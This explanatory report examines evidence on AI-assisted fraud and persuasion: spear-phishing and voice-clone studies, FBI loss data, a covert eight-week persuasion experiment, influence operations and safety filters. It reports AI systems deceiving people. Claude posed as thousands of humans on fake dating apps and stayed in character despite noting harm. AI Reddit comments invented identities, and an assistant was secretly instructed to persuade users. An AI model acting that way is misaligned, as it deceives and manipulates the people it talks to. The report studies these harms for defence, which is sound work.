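In phishing, a fraudster sends a message while posing as someone trustworthy, usually to get the reader to click a link, reveal a password or pay. In spear phishing, the fraudster writes for a particular person, which used to take a lot of research. *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 test of whether AI could do the research and the writing.

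Researchers recruited 101 people around universities who agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails", and randomly divided them into four groups. One group received ordinary spam, another received an email written by human experts, and a third received emails that an AI had written after looking up each recipient online. The fourth received AI emails that a human had checked and sometimes edited. Every link led to a harmless survey.

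The spam got 12% of its recipients to click, the experts' email 54%, the AI's emails 54% and the edited AI emails 56%. Each group had only about 25 people, so the AI could be some 28 percentage points better or worse than the experts without the experiment detecting it. The link also displayed wrongly in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and for some reason 72% of those recipients clicked, compared with only about 38% of the 13 who received normal ones. Without this formatting error, the AI might have looked better than the experts.

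About 40% of the people who received AI emails said the personal details had made them more trusting, compared with about 20% for the experts' email, but similar numbers clicked. The experts' email described a research project broad enough to interest almost anyone at a university. As in the political experiments, a good general message did about as well as a tailored one. Heiding and colleagues doubt that the general email would work on a more varied list of people.

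In a 2025 test, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, and 11% fell for one. The rate among students was about five times as high, but the emails and the recruitment were different, so the gap doesn't show that older people are more careful. No group received emails written by human fraudsters, so the test can't measure what the AI added. In both experiments, a reader who clicked would still have to enter a password or send money before losing anything.

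AI's time savings are better established than any gain in persuasion. Researching a target and writing the email by hand took Heiding and colleagues an average of 34 minutes, though they timed only four targets. Checking and correcting the AI's work took less than three minutes. Each fully automated email needed no human work and cost about four cents. The AI found accurate and sufficient information about 88% of the participants and looked up the wrong person in 4% of cases.

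### Cloned voices

A fraudster can also use AI to copy a particular person's voice from a recording. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid played real and cloned voices to volunteers. The volunteers judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. They recognised a cloned voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time.

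People know their relatives' voices better than those of strangers in an experiment. But a caller who claims to be a grandchild in trouble is helped by panic, a poor phone line and a conversation of only a minute or two. We can't tell from the listening test whether familiarity with the voice would outweigh these advantages, or how many people would pay.

### When a conversation pays

AI can increase fraud without being any more persuasive than a human, simply by making conversations cheaper. Let *p* be the chance that a conversation succeeds, *G* the gain if it does, and *C* its cost. The conversation pays on average when

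*p* × *G* > *C*,

so the break-even chance is *C* ÷ *G*. Suppose, with purely illustrative figures, that the gain is $2,000. If a conversation costs $20 of a worker's time, the fraudster needs to succeed with 1% of targets, or one in a hundred. If AI reduces the cost to $0.50, 0.025% is enough, which is one in four thousand.

The compounds drop poor and sceptical people early for a reason that Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research described in 2012. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, he argued that fraudsters benefit from using a well-known and implausible story. Sending emails costs almost nothing, but each person who replies takes up time, and most will back out before paying. An implausible story puts off the doubters at the start.

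Cheaper conversations give fraudsters less need to be selective about whom they target. The table uses a hypothetical gang that can reach 1,000 trusting people, each with a 2% chance of losing $2,000, and 100,000 wary people, each with a 0.1% chance of losing the same amount.

| | 1,000 trusting people | 100,000 wary people |
|---|---|---|
| Expected victims | 20 | 100 |
| Expected takings | $40,000 | $200,000 |
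| Profit at $20 per conversation | $20,000 | −$1,800,000 |
| Profit at $0.50 per conversation | $39,500 | $150,000 |

At $20 per conversation, the gang leaves the wary people alone. At $0.50, it talks to everyone, and the number of victims rises from 20 to 120, although each person is as hard to deceive as before. People who are too careful or too poor to interest a fraudster today could therefore face more attempts.

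This calculation leaves out the cost of the senior workers who handle extraction. Suppose the AI hands over one in every hundred wary people, and each takes up $100 of a senior worker's time. That adds $1 per conversation and cuts the profit from the wary group to $50,000. If the AI hands over two in a hundred and the number of victims stays the same, the gang makes a loss of $50,000 on the group. An AI that befriended many people but persuaded few to invest would therefore bring back Herley's problem at the most expensive stage, and the gang would need a way to tell which of those people will pay.

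The $20 in the example is probably too high for a compound that uses trafficked labour, which insiders said is still cheaper than AI. Compounds can also make money from captives' families, one of which paid $40,000 to get a relative out of Myanmar. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, suggested to Greenberg that the syndicates may not yet feel forced to automate.

Fraudsters who don't hold workers captive have more reason to automate. Erin West, a former California prosecutor who now runs an anti-scam organisation, told Greenberg that AI could move the work from large compounds to "somebody's two-bedroom apartment". That would spare some people from forced labour, but the police would lose their most visible target. Raids on the compounds could also push the syndicates to automate by making human workers riskier to keep.

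Heiding and colleagues did a similar calculation for phishing, partly with measured values. They assumed that a successful attack brings in $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to money, a rate borrowed from ordinary online marketing. An email then earns about $1.73 on average, whether an expert or an AI writes it. An expert's half hour of work on an email costs about $1.13 at the average world wage. The AI email costs about 9 cents, including a minute of someone's time. With AI, profit per email rises from about $0.60 to $1.63, but profit per hour of human work rises from $1.20 to $98.

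That hourly figure probably makes phishing look too profitable, the researchers say, because it ignores the time it takes to turn a click into money. They also estimate that building the system would cost about $16,000, so a fraudster would have to email nearly 10,000 people to break even, or about 46,000 at the lowest success rate they considered.

### A dating service full of machines

Gressel and colleagues found no compound where AI carried on the whole courtship, but a China-based company running a different kind of fraud has come much closer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and then to play most of the people on them. The company told users, mostly in the United States, that everyone on the apps was human. In two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented people in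 conversation with at least 25,000 users.

Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in that time, or up to 94 for each user. It was instructed never to admit to being automated and to avoid requests for photographs or video calls. The software also tracked which users were becoming suspicious. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people whom the company paid per message or call. They made the live video calls and followed users back on social media, which helped the other profiles look genuine. Another AI model suggested three replies to each message, and these workers tapped one.

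Unlike romance-baiting, the apps made money from the chat itself. Users had a limited allowance of messages and matches and bought more with in-app coins. The company needed no fake investment and no senior worker to close the deal, which probably explains why it could automate so much. When each message earns a little, even a conversation that leads nowhere can make money.

Anthropic gives no figure for what users lost. The amounts may often have been small compared with a romance-baiting victim's savings, but the harm wasn't only financial. Some users told the invented people about serious illness or acute distress. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, the model's written reasoning mentioned the harm, but its next reply stayed in character.

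A network that OpenAI described in June 2025, probably based in Cambodia, used ChatGPT much as the insiders in the compounds do, to write and translate short messages in several languages. It offered people high pay for trivial online tasks, such as liking posts, and later tried to get money out of them.

Both accounts come from AI companies that investigated their own customers. The companies have unusually direct evidence because they can see what the fraudsters typed, but they see much less of what happened to the victims. They also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its examples are among the most notable and novel, not typical misuse. A fraudster who runs an open model on his own computer would not appear in such reports.

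### What the loss figures count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers just over a million complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, with total losses of $20.9 billion. Of these complaints, 22,364 were "AI related", and they accounted for $893 million of the losses.

| Type of fraud | All reported losses | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
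| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| All reported crime | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

Business email compromise is fraud through hijacked or imitated business accounts, such as an email in which the "chief executive" orders a payment. The romance category includes more than $5 million from "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, often with a cloned voice. Romance-baiting probably falls mostly under investment fraud, because the FBI assigns each complaint to only one category and the victim's money goes into a fake investment. The FBI attributes $7.2 billion of losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud, committed largely by criminal organisations in Southeast Asia.

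The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if it refers to artificial intelligence. This could include complaints from people who lost money on a fake "AI trading program" that involved no AI, or who merely suspected that a photograph was artificial. It would leave out the widower's case if he never learned that his friend had been using ChatGPT. Such omissions could be very large. If other compounds resemble those that the 34 insiders described, AI had a part in most of the $7.2 billion, a total more than eleven times the investment losses counted as AI-related.

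Many victims may well be unaware of how much fraudsters use AI, and the interviews support this. The FBI treats the gap between $632 million and more than $8 billion as proof of it, but the gap can't prove it, because it would be the same if most of the fraudsters had used no AI.

The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average. This is mainly because investment fraud, where losses are large, makes up a bigger share of the AI-related complaints. But even among investment complaints, the AI-related ones averaged $145,000, compared with $118,000 for all investment complaints. AI may help fraudsters take more, or people who have lost more may write more detailed complaints, which are more likely to mention AI.

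To measure how much AI adds to fraud losses, we would need to know how much fraudsters would have stolen without it, which we couldn't learn even from perfect records of AI use. Romance-baiting was a large business before ChatGPT, and a worker who now translates with ChatGPT might otherwise have used an older translation program and deceived the same victim.

Yearly fraud totals are only weak evidence of AI's effect. Losses reported to the FBI rose by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, but ChatGPT appeared too late to have much effect on those figures, in November 2022. Losses then rose by 21% in 2023, 33% in 2024 and 26% in 2025, though the 2024 and 2025 increases were the largest in dollars, at more than $4 billion each. Changes in cryptocurrency use, policing and people's willingness to report could have affected these numbers. The FBI's comparison tables for older victims contain no AI-related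 figures for 2023 or 2024, so they can't show a trend either.

Comparing losses across countries with different languages might provide a better test. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that ChatGPT lets them write like native speakers in Arabic, Portuguese, Italian and other languages that few of them know. If AI has greatly expanded romance-baiting, losses should have risen fastest in countries where a language barrier once kept these fraudsters out.

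## Does AI persuasion work on voters outside experiments?

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion in real elections is indirect, because voters who change their minds after talking to a chatbot don't file complaints, as fraud victims can, may not remember what convinced them, and vote in secret. The closest to a direct test is an experiment in which people used a chatbot for their own purposes for three months.

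### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what might happen if an AI company secretly instructed its chatbot to push a political opinion. They built an assistant much like ChatGPT and emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to recruit participants. For the first four weeks, participants got used to the assistant and earned small payments for tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. The researchers asked people who already used another chatbot to provide a file describing their preferences, so that the new assistant would have this information from the start.

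In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For 1,422 of them, the assistant now had hidden instructions to argue against their opinion on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whether or not they work. It could do this only briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally. A control group of 1,106 people used the assistant without these instructions. The remaining 632 did the same for eight weeks, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, as in a typical laboratory experiment. Everyone earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations.

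Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected it to be an easy subject. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it can come up in conversations about jobs, household budgets or automation. But after five weeks, only a third of the people with the biased assistant had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then gave all three groups a daily economic news story and a list of suggested topics. By the end, 60% of those with the biased assistant had seen at least one mention, but basic income had come up in only 3.4% of their conversations.

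| | Eight weeks of quiet persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Movement on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in share on the AI's side, for a payment of $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Typical length of the AI's case (words) | 54 per conversation that raised it | 212 |

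The quiet effect is barely statistically significant. Velez and colleagues had planned a one-sided test, which checks for movement in only one direction, and the confidence interval starts almost exactly at zero. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment showed no effect and no sign of one building up.

The subject came up rarely, which explains part of the gap between the two results. The hidden instructions raised by 51 percentage points the share of people who saw the assistant argue its side, so the effect on those people was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations. That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark is presumably much less persuasive than a conversation devoted to the subject.

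The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because people who had it answered the survey questions straight afterwards, while many in the other group had last seen an argument days or weeks before. In Lin and colleagues' American election experiment, about a third of the initial effect remained after a month. If the effect of the open conversation faded at that rate, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.12, less than twice the estimate for people who saw the quiet arguments. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later that would have measured the fading, but they cancelled it because the effect of the quiet arguments was so small.

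The researchers looked separately at people whose conversations had offered an opening to bring up basic income in the 24 hours before the survey. Among them, seeing an argument had an estimated effect of 0.14 standard deviations. Chance could have affected this figure, and so could self-selection, since people who talk about money the day before a survey may differ from those who don't.

People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings saw more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest openings, but their opinions moved no further. This suggests that more frequent remarks wouldn't have been much more persuasive. But the overall effect was so small that the experiment could easily have missed a difference between the two groups.

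The assistant could persuade people when they discussed the relevant subject with it. In an earlier test, Velez and colleagues paid the participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had been secretly told to be positive with some and balanced with others. The positive version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

Compared with the control group, people with the biased assistant were slightly more likely to think it was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, with each difference about 0.12 standard deviations. They didn't use the assistant detectably less during the experiment, but they were earning money for using it. A company that made its chatbot argue more often or more forcefully would probably have a bigger effect, but more people would notice the bias.

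Other features of the experiment could have made its estimate of the effect too high or too low. Ordinary users aren't paid to hold ten conversations a week, and opinions on abortion or a presidential candidate would be harder to change. But the researchers deliberately kept the instructions mild, didn't use post-training to make the models more persuasive, and told participants beforehand that they might see persuasive information. About half the participants were registered Democrats and only a sixth were Republicans.

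The experiment tests whether an AI company could quietly steer its users on one issue, which it couldn't do if its assistant kept raising politics. A campaign's chatbot can discuss politics openly, but the campaign doesn't have the company's existing audience and has to get people to talk to it. The nurse might use an assistant every day to plan meals around her night shifts and never discuss the election with it. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote.

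### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues estimate that AI persuasion costs $48–$74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for conventional advertising. (According to Simon, the published version gives the upper figure as $75.) The estimate depends mostly on the cost of starting a conversation. To measure that cost, Chen and colleagues recruited people in three ways.

| How they found people to talk | Conversations | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
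|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta's platforms | 55 | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with an offer of $1 for talking | 102 | $2.64 | $53 |
| The survey site Prolific | – | $2.39 | $48 |

The AI itself cost only about five cents per conversation. To estimate the cost of persuading one person, the researchers used their survey experiment, in which a conversation still raised support for cheaper college fees for undocumented immigrants by about 5 percentage points a month later. At that rate, persuading one person takes 20 conversations, which cost about $74 in total at $3.68 each.

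A video advertisement had also produced an effect of about 5 percentage points after a month, but Chen and colleagues discounted it because people in a survey have to watch the video and people at home can ignore it. They asked 12 experts how much of the survey effect would survive in the real world and used the lowest answer, 1%, which reduced the effect to 0.05 percentage points. At $50 per thousand viewings, or $0.05 each, the cost per persuaded voter was $0.05 ÷ 0.0005, or $100.

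Different assumptions could easily reverse the comparison. The median expert expected 14% of the survey effect to survive, which would make advertising cost about $7 per persuaded voter. The chatbot's figure assumes its whole survey effect survives. If only half did, the cost would double to between $96 and $148. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people on Prolific seemed more willing to engage with the chatbot than people who came through Meta. For both methods, they also counted a changed opinion on college fees as a vote.

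Chen and colleagues doubted that chatbots could reach enough people. Prolific had about 110,000 active American users, so a chatbot that talked to all of them would win about 5,500 votes. On Meta, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the paid offer (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. If half of all American adults saw the offer and responded at the same rate, the campaign would gain about 57,000 votes. A month of YouTube advertising would reach 42 million people and gain about 21,000 votes.

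On these figures, the chatbot wins more votes than the advertisements, but only because it reaches three times as many people and is assumed to persuade them as well as it did people in a small test. The researchers consider 57,000 a likely upper limit because their advertisement came from a university, which people may trust more than a campaign. A campaign can also buy television and other advertising in addition to YouTube, whereas with a chatbot it would probably first reach the people most willing to chat.

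### From contacts to votes

A campaign can estimate its gain by multiplying four numbers:

votes gained = voters contacted × share who talk × effect on those who talk × share of the effect that lasts until polling day.

The table applies this to a campaign that contacts a million voters. All the inputs are invented, but the middle value for the share of contacted voters who talk is close to what Convos achieved in Wisconsin and what Chen and colleagues found on Meta.

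| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who talk | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |
| Conversations | 2,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Effect on voting (percentage points) | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Share that lasts | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Votes gained | 10 | 250 | 4,000 |

In the middle case, doubling the AI's persuasiveness would gain another 250 votes, while getting 5% of voters to talk to it would gain another 1,000. Better models can help a campaign only with the people who reply, and so far very few do.

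Each voter who switches from the opponent changes the margin by two votes, so when a million people vote, the middle case changes the margin by at most 0.05 percentage points and the high case by at most 0.8. The middle case would decide almost no elections, while the high case would decide some. But the high case assumes that a campaign does well on every input at once and that its opponent doesn't use the same technology.

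An AI company with ten million voters among its users wouldn't need to pay to reach them. If Velez and colleagues' estimated effect of 1 percentage point carried over to voting, the company would win 100,000 votes by quietly persuading its users. But the confidence interval for that estimate includes zero, and the researchers expect smaller effects in a prominent election than on basic income.

### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

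More American campaigns tried AI texting before the November 2026 midterms. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in strongly Republican West Virginia. Parsi personally opposed AI and had drafted a proposal to block data centres that local people didn't want, but he used chatbots to text voters as another way to make people feel that his campaign was listening. Such bots can hold thousands of conversations a day, and some try to change people's minds.

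Holding thousands of conversations a day helps a campaign with few volunteers, and so does a record of voters' concerns, but neither shows that anyone changed their vote. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign in which only 1.7% of targeted voters replied. Of those, 10–20% stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, or about two or three of every thousand voters contacted. That hour runs from a voter's first text to their last, so it may include long silences.

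Even a high response rate wouldn't show that the texts had persuaded anyone. People who chat with a candidate's bot may already support the candidate or enjoy arguing with the bot. To measure an effect, the campaign would have to leave a random group of voters untexted and compare them with the voters it texted. It could check turnout cheaply, because American states record who voted. Finding out whom people voted for would require a survey, which some would ignore and others might not answer honestly.

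### Influence operations

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two such operations, one Russian and one Iranian, whose ChatGPT accounts the company had closed.

The Russian group secretly ran a research institute in Latin America, the Social Research Center, through an invented person named Mia Clark. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the institute hired local people, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. These hires seem to have written much of what the institute published. The Russians used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence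 Operations* (2026). The group also produced fakes intended to damage Ukraine's reputation or influence local politics.

Some of these fakes provoked a public response. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the group released an audio clip in which an employee of the state water company seemed to say the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government issued a denial (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). In Peru, the operators claimed to have sent schools a fake official email about events honouring a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some of which quoted a Polish member of the European Parliament.

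The Iranian operation invented at least seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write to editors. It placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, but Johnson reports that many drew few comments or reactions on social media. It also produced batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention.

OpenAI rates such operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a message spreads beyond the accounts that started it. The Russian operation got a 5, the first OpenAI has given. The Iranian articles got a 4 and the comments a 2. OpenAI had rated few of the earlier operations above 2.

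A high rating shows that a message reached people and that institutions responded, but not that anyone believed it. The Bolivian government, for example, might deny a rumour because the public believed it, or as a precaution. OpenAI also warned that the Russian operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

It is also hard to tell how much AI contributed. Bot Mutiny quotes OpenAI's view that both operations resembled those of the "pre-AI age" and that AI made some of the work easier. The Russian group's reach seems to have come largely from its front organisation, its fakes and the news outlets that covered them. Of the 30 operations OpenAI has exposed, those that got material into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts.

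Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial operation in which AI played a more central part. A company sold political influence to clients in several countries through more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook. Claude wrote posts in each account's persona and decided when the account should like, share, comment on or ignore other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones. None of their posts went viral, though Anthropic says the operator wanted steady contact more than sudden popularity. An interaction could be just a fake account liking a real person's post, so the number of interactions is very weak evidence of persuasion.

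Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report again included influence operations among the activity the company had disrupted. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) describes two cases from that report. Iranian state propagandists had Claude draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, and a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to produce large numbers of articles. DiResta concludes that AI can increase both the quantity and quality of foreign propaganda, but that its effect on public opinion is still in question.

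Propaganda campaigns may not aim to change opinions. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University studied Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that spread false stories about Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy's extravagance. They explained to Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, that they tracked each story by counting posts on X that contained both Zelenskyy's name and a word rarely mentioned with it before. For example, almost no one had mentioned him together with Cartier until the campaign claimed that his wife had spent a million dollars on its jewellery. Across 11 stories, an average of 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy were about the new story in the week after it appeared.

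That is a large measured effect, but only on what people discuss. A count of posts includes those from people who mocked or debunked the story, as well as from the campaign's own paid influencers. Linvill and Warren also chose well-documented stories, which may have spread further than most. Linvill argues that changing the conversation can be as powerful as changing minds, partly because politicians may mistake what people talk about for what they believe. The study did not measure how much AI added to the stories' spread.

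Chatbots can also spread propaganda without anyone programming them to. The day after early voting began in Texas in October 2026, a video that was probably made with AI falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. AI tools from Google and Microsoft then repeated its claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A voter who would ignore a stranger's video might believe the same accusation when a chatbot repeats it in answer to her question. The incident doesn't show how many voters saw the tools' answers or believed them.

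### The covert test on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to measure persuasion among people who didn't know they were in an experiment. They argued that laboratory participants are unusual because they are paid and know they are being watched. From late 2024 to early 2025, they used language models to write more than a thousand comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to comments that change their view. Some of the AI comments used personal details that another model had guessed from the poster's history.

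The researchers reported in a draft that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments. Linch puts the AI at the 98th percentile of the forum's users. When OpenAI had people rate arguments GPT-4o wrote in the style of the same forum, the model reached only about the 78th percentile. Like other ratings of how persuasive a message seems, that figure may not match the arguments' actual effect on readers.

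The forum's moderators learned of the experiment in 2025 and made it public, and it was widely condemned. The researchers had not asked the users or the moderators for permission, and the forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments. The AI had also supported its arguments by posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. People had answered these comments in good faith, sometimes on painful subjects. The researchers decided not to publish the study.

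The results are weak evidence that AI persuades better than people. The researchers compared AI comments that were all written to win a delta with the forum's ordinary comments, many of which are brief or make no serious attempt to persuade. They didn't randomly assign posts to an AI or a human persuader. A user can also award a delta for a small change of mind, so the success rate is a poor measure of how far opinions moved. Invented experiences may explain much of the AI's success, and the comparison can't separate their effect from that of the arguments. Because the study never appeared in a journal, outside researchers have had little chance to check its methods or data.

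Linch nevertheless finds the study informative because people who misuse AI will also lie and ignore the rules. This is a reasonable point about deception, which most laboratory experiments avoid. But the people on this forum had asked strangers to change their minds, so the AI didn't have to get their attention first, as a campaign must with the voters it contacts.

### Why is there so little sign of it?

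Tadepalli accepts that AI is more persuasive than experts in experiments, but argues that if it worked in politics we should see the results by now. His main example is the midterms, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending and did badly. If AI had produced a late swing, he argues, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

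We can learn little from this about conversational AI. An advertisement can use AI to create cheap pictures and still make an ordinary case, so there is no reason to expect it to be unusually persuasive. Polls also go wrong for many other reasons, such as misjudging who will turn out, and a four-point error could hide a smaller effect in either direction. If the advertisements changed minds before the last polls, those polls would already reflect the change.

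Tadepalli's other evidence is the poor record of influence operations. None of the five in OpenAI's first report, in 2024, rated above 2 on the Breakout Scale, and some used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because no one else did. The Russian operation of 2026 shows that such groups can now get much further, though more through old-fashioned methods than through AI's skill at arguing. Tadepalli also doubts that obvious bot accounts on social media persuade anyone. He may be right, but that leaves out the bots that readers mistake for people.

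Tadepalli, Linch and Simon point out that people in an experiment have agreed to give the AI their attention, while a canvasser has to stop someone from shutting the door. This explanation is stronger than the claim that nothing has happened. Simon calls persuasiveness the easy part and considers it much harder to get attention and change settled opinions. The field experiment, the advertising test and the reply rates all support this view. Linch counts winning attention as part of persuasion. By that definition, he places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional, because he gives more weight to its modest visible impact than to the laboratory results.

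People who expect AI persuasion to have larger effects can reply that it is too early to judge. Campaigns have only begun to use AI texting, and a bot that deceives voters or a volunteer who rehearses with a model may leave no public trace. The American government may also have dismantled much of its capacity to monitor influence operations, as Jackson notes. Velez and colleagues add that opportunities for persuasion may grow as people use chatbots in more of their lives, and that even an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election.

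Small effects on voting are hard to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 1 percentage point, a simple experiment needs about 39,000 people in each of two groups. But if only 1% of the voters a bot contacts talk to it, and the conversation shifts their votes by 5 points, the average effect on everyone contacted is 0.05 points. Detecting that would take about 16 million people in each group. Election results and national polls therefore can't rule out effects of this size, though they count against the idea that AI is already moving whole electorates.

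However, the possibility that an effect has gone undetected isn't evidence that it is large. An effect too small to detect among millions of voters can change the result only in an extremely close race, where many other things could also change it, such as rain or a better leaflet. A campaign deciding how to spend its money would need to know whether a chatbot gains more votes than alternatives such as leaflets.

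Campaigns could test whether AI persuades voters by running an experiment only among people who reply to the bot. The bot would try to persuade a random half of them and only answer the others' practical questions, such as where to vote. About 3,100 people would be enough to detect a 5-point effect. Convos had 10,000 conversations in Wisconsin, so it could have reached that number if about a third of those voters had answered a survey afterwards.

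## What can AI developers do to prevent misuse?

A company that runs a language model on its own computers can act against misuse by setting rules for customers, training the model, scanning messages as they pass through, and closing accounts. Banks and election officials usually learn of a fraud or covert campaign much later.

AI developers mostly see text, and the text often looks harmless. The harm lies in the user's purpose, which the user can keep out of the conversation. A message asking how a hospital appointment went could come from a real friend or from someone defrauding a widower. A student, a candidate and a foreign government might all request the same argument for higher hospital spending.

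### Rules and refusals

Usage rules are the cheapest measure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) mentions a ban on using the company's tools for political campaigning or lobbying. Anthropic says it updates its usage policy, and the classifiers that separate permitted text from forbidden text, based on how people use its models. Rules work best on people with something to lose. A firm that sells chatbots to campaigns has a reputation and customers to protect, so it has a reason to comply or to find a supplier with looser rules. A fraud gang in Myanmar will ignore the rules, so their only use is to give the developer grounds for closing the gang's accounts.

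Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. During post-training, they reward the model for declining such requests until it also declines similar ones it hasn't seen. This works when the request itself reveals the harm, as when someone asks for a letter threatening pensioners with arrest over unpaid tax. But a worker in a romance-baiting scam might only ask for a translation of "I made soup tonight and thought of you". A model that refused this would also refuse couples who speak different languages. Many of the scam compounds' requests to ChatGPT are like this, so training the model to be more suspicious would offend many ordinary users for each fraudster it stopped.

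Developers expect models to disclose that they are AI when asked, but Gressel and colleagues found that this rule did not hold for models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

### Filters on messages

A filter is a separate program that reads messages and flags those that seem to belong to a forbidden category, such as harassment or crime. Gressel and colleagues tested three filters that companies offer to chatbot developers: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective.

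The researchers couldn't ethically send victims' real conversations to these companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-baiting conversations. Each covered seven days, with 30 to 50 turns a day, and used tactics from a scam playbook, such as flattery and talk of a shared future. The conversations stopped before the stage where the fraudster takes the victim's money. Three experts on these scams checked 40% of the conversations for realism. For comparison, the researchers generated tax scams, online shopping scams and ordinary chats. The table shows how often each filter flagged at least one message in a conversation.

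| Type of conversation | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation API | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online shopping scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

Gressel and colleagues put the true detection rate for romance-baiting conversations at zero for all three filters. OpenAI's filter flagged nearly a fifth of the conversations, but when the researchers read the flagged messages, they found that every flag was a mistake. In one case, the filter had classified affectionate teasing about someone's awkwardness as harassment. Because a week of conversation contains hundreds of messages, a filter could flag a fifth of the conversations while misjudging fewer than one message in a thousand.

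Llama Guard's other results show that a filter can recognise fraud when the wording makes it obvious, such as when tax scammers threaten people or shopping scammers ask for the return of an overpayment. The other two filters look mainly for abusive language, which is probably why they missed every kind of scam.

Real fraudsters may be less careful than GPT-4.1, and a filter might do better once the conversation turned to deposits and withdrawal fees. But senior workers usually handle that stage themselves, so a developer whose model befriended the victim might never see those messages. The test also covered only the filters that companies offer to others, and OpenAI, Google and Meta may run better checks on their own users.

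### Looking at a whole account

Gressel and colleagues propose examining how a conversation develops, for example whether it becomes intimate unusually fast and then turns to money. An account's full history could reveal more, because an affectionate message looks normal until the same account has sent them to forty people under forty names. The company behind the fake dating apps had Claude play thousands of invented people, a pattern that no single message would reveal.

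Fraudulent accounts are rare, so even an accurate detector would flag many honest users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has ten million accounts and fraudsters run 1,000 of them. A detector that finds 90% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags one honest account in a thousand would flag 900 fraudsters and about 10,000 honest users. If the developer closed every flagged account, it would ban about 11 honest users for each fraudster. To avoid this, the developer needs staff to review the flags, or a detector that flags fewer accounts but misses more fraud.

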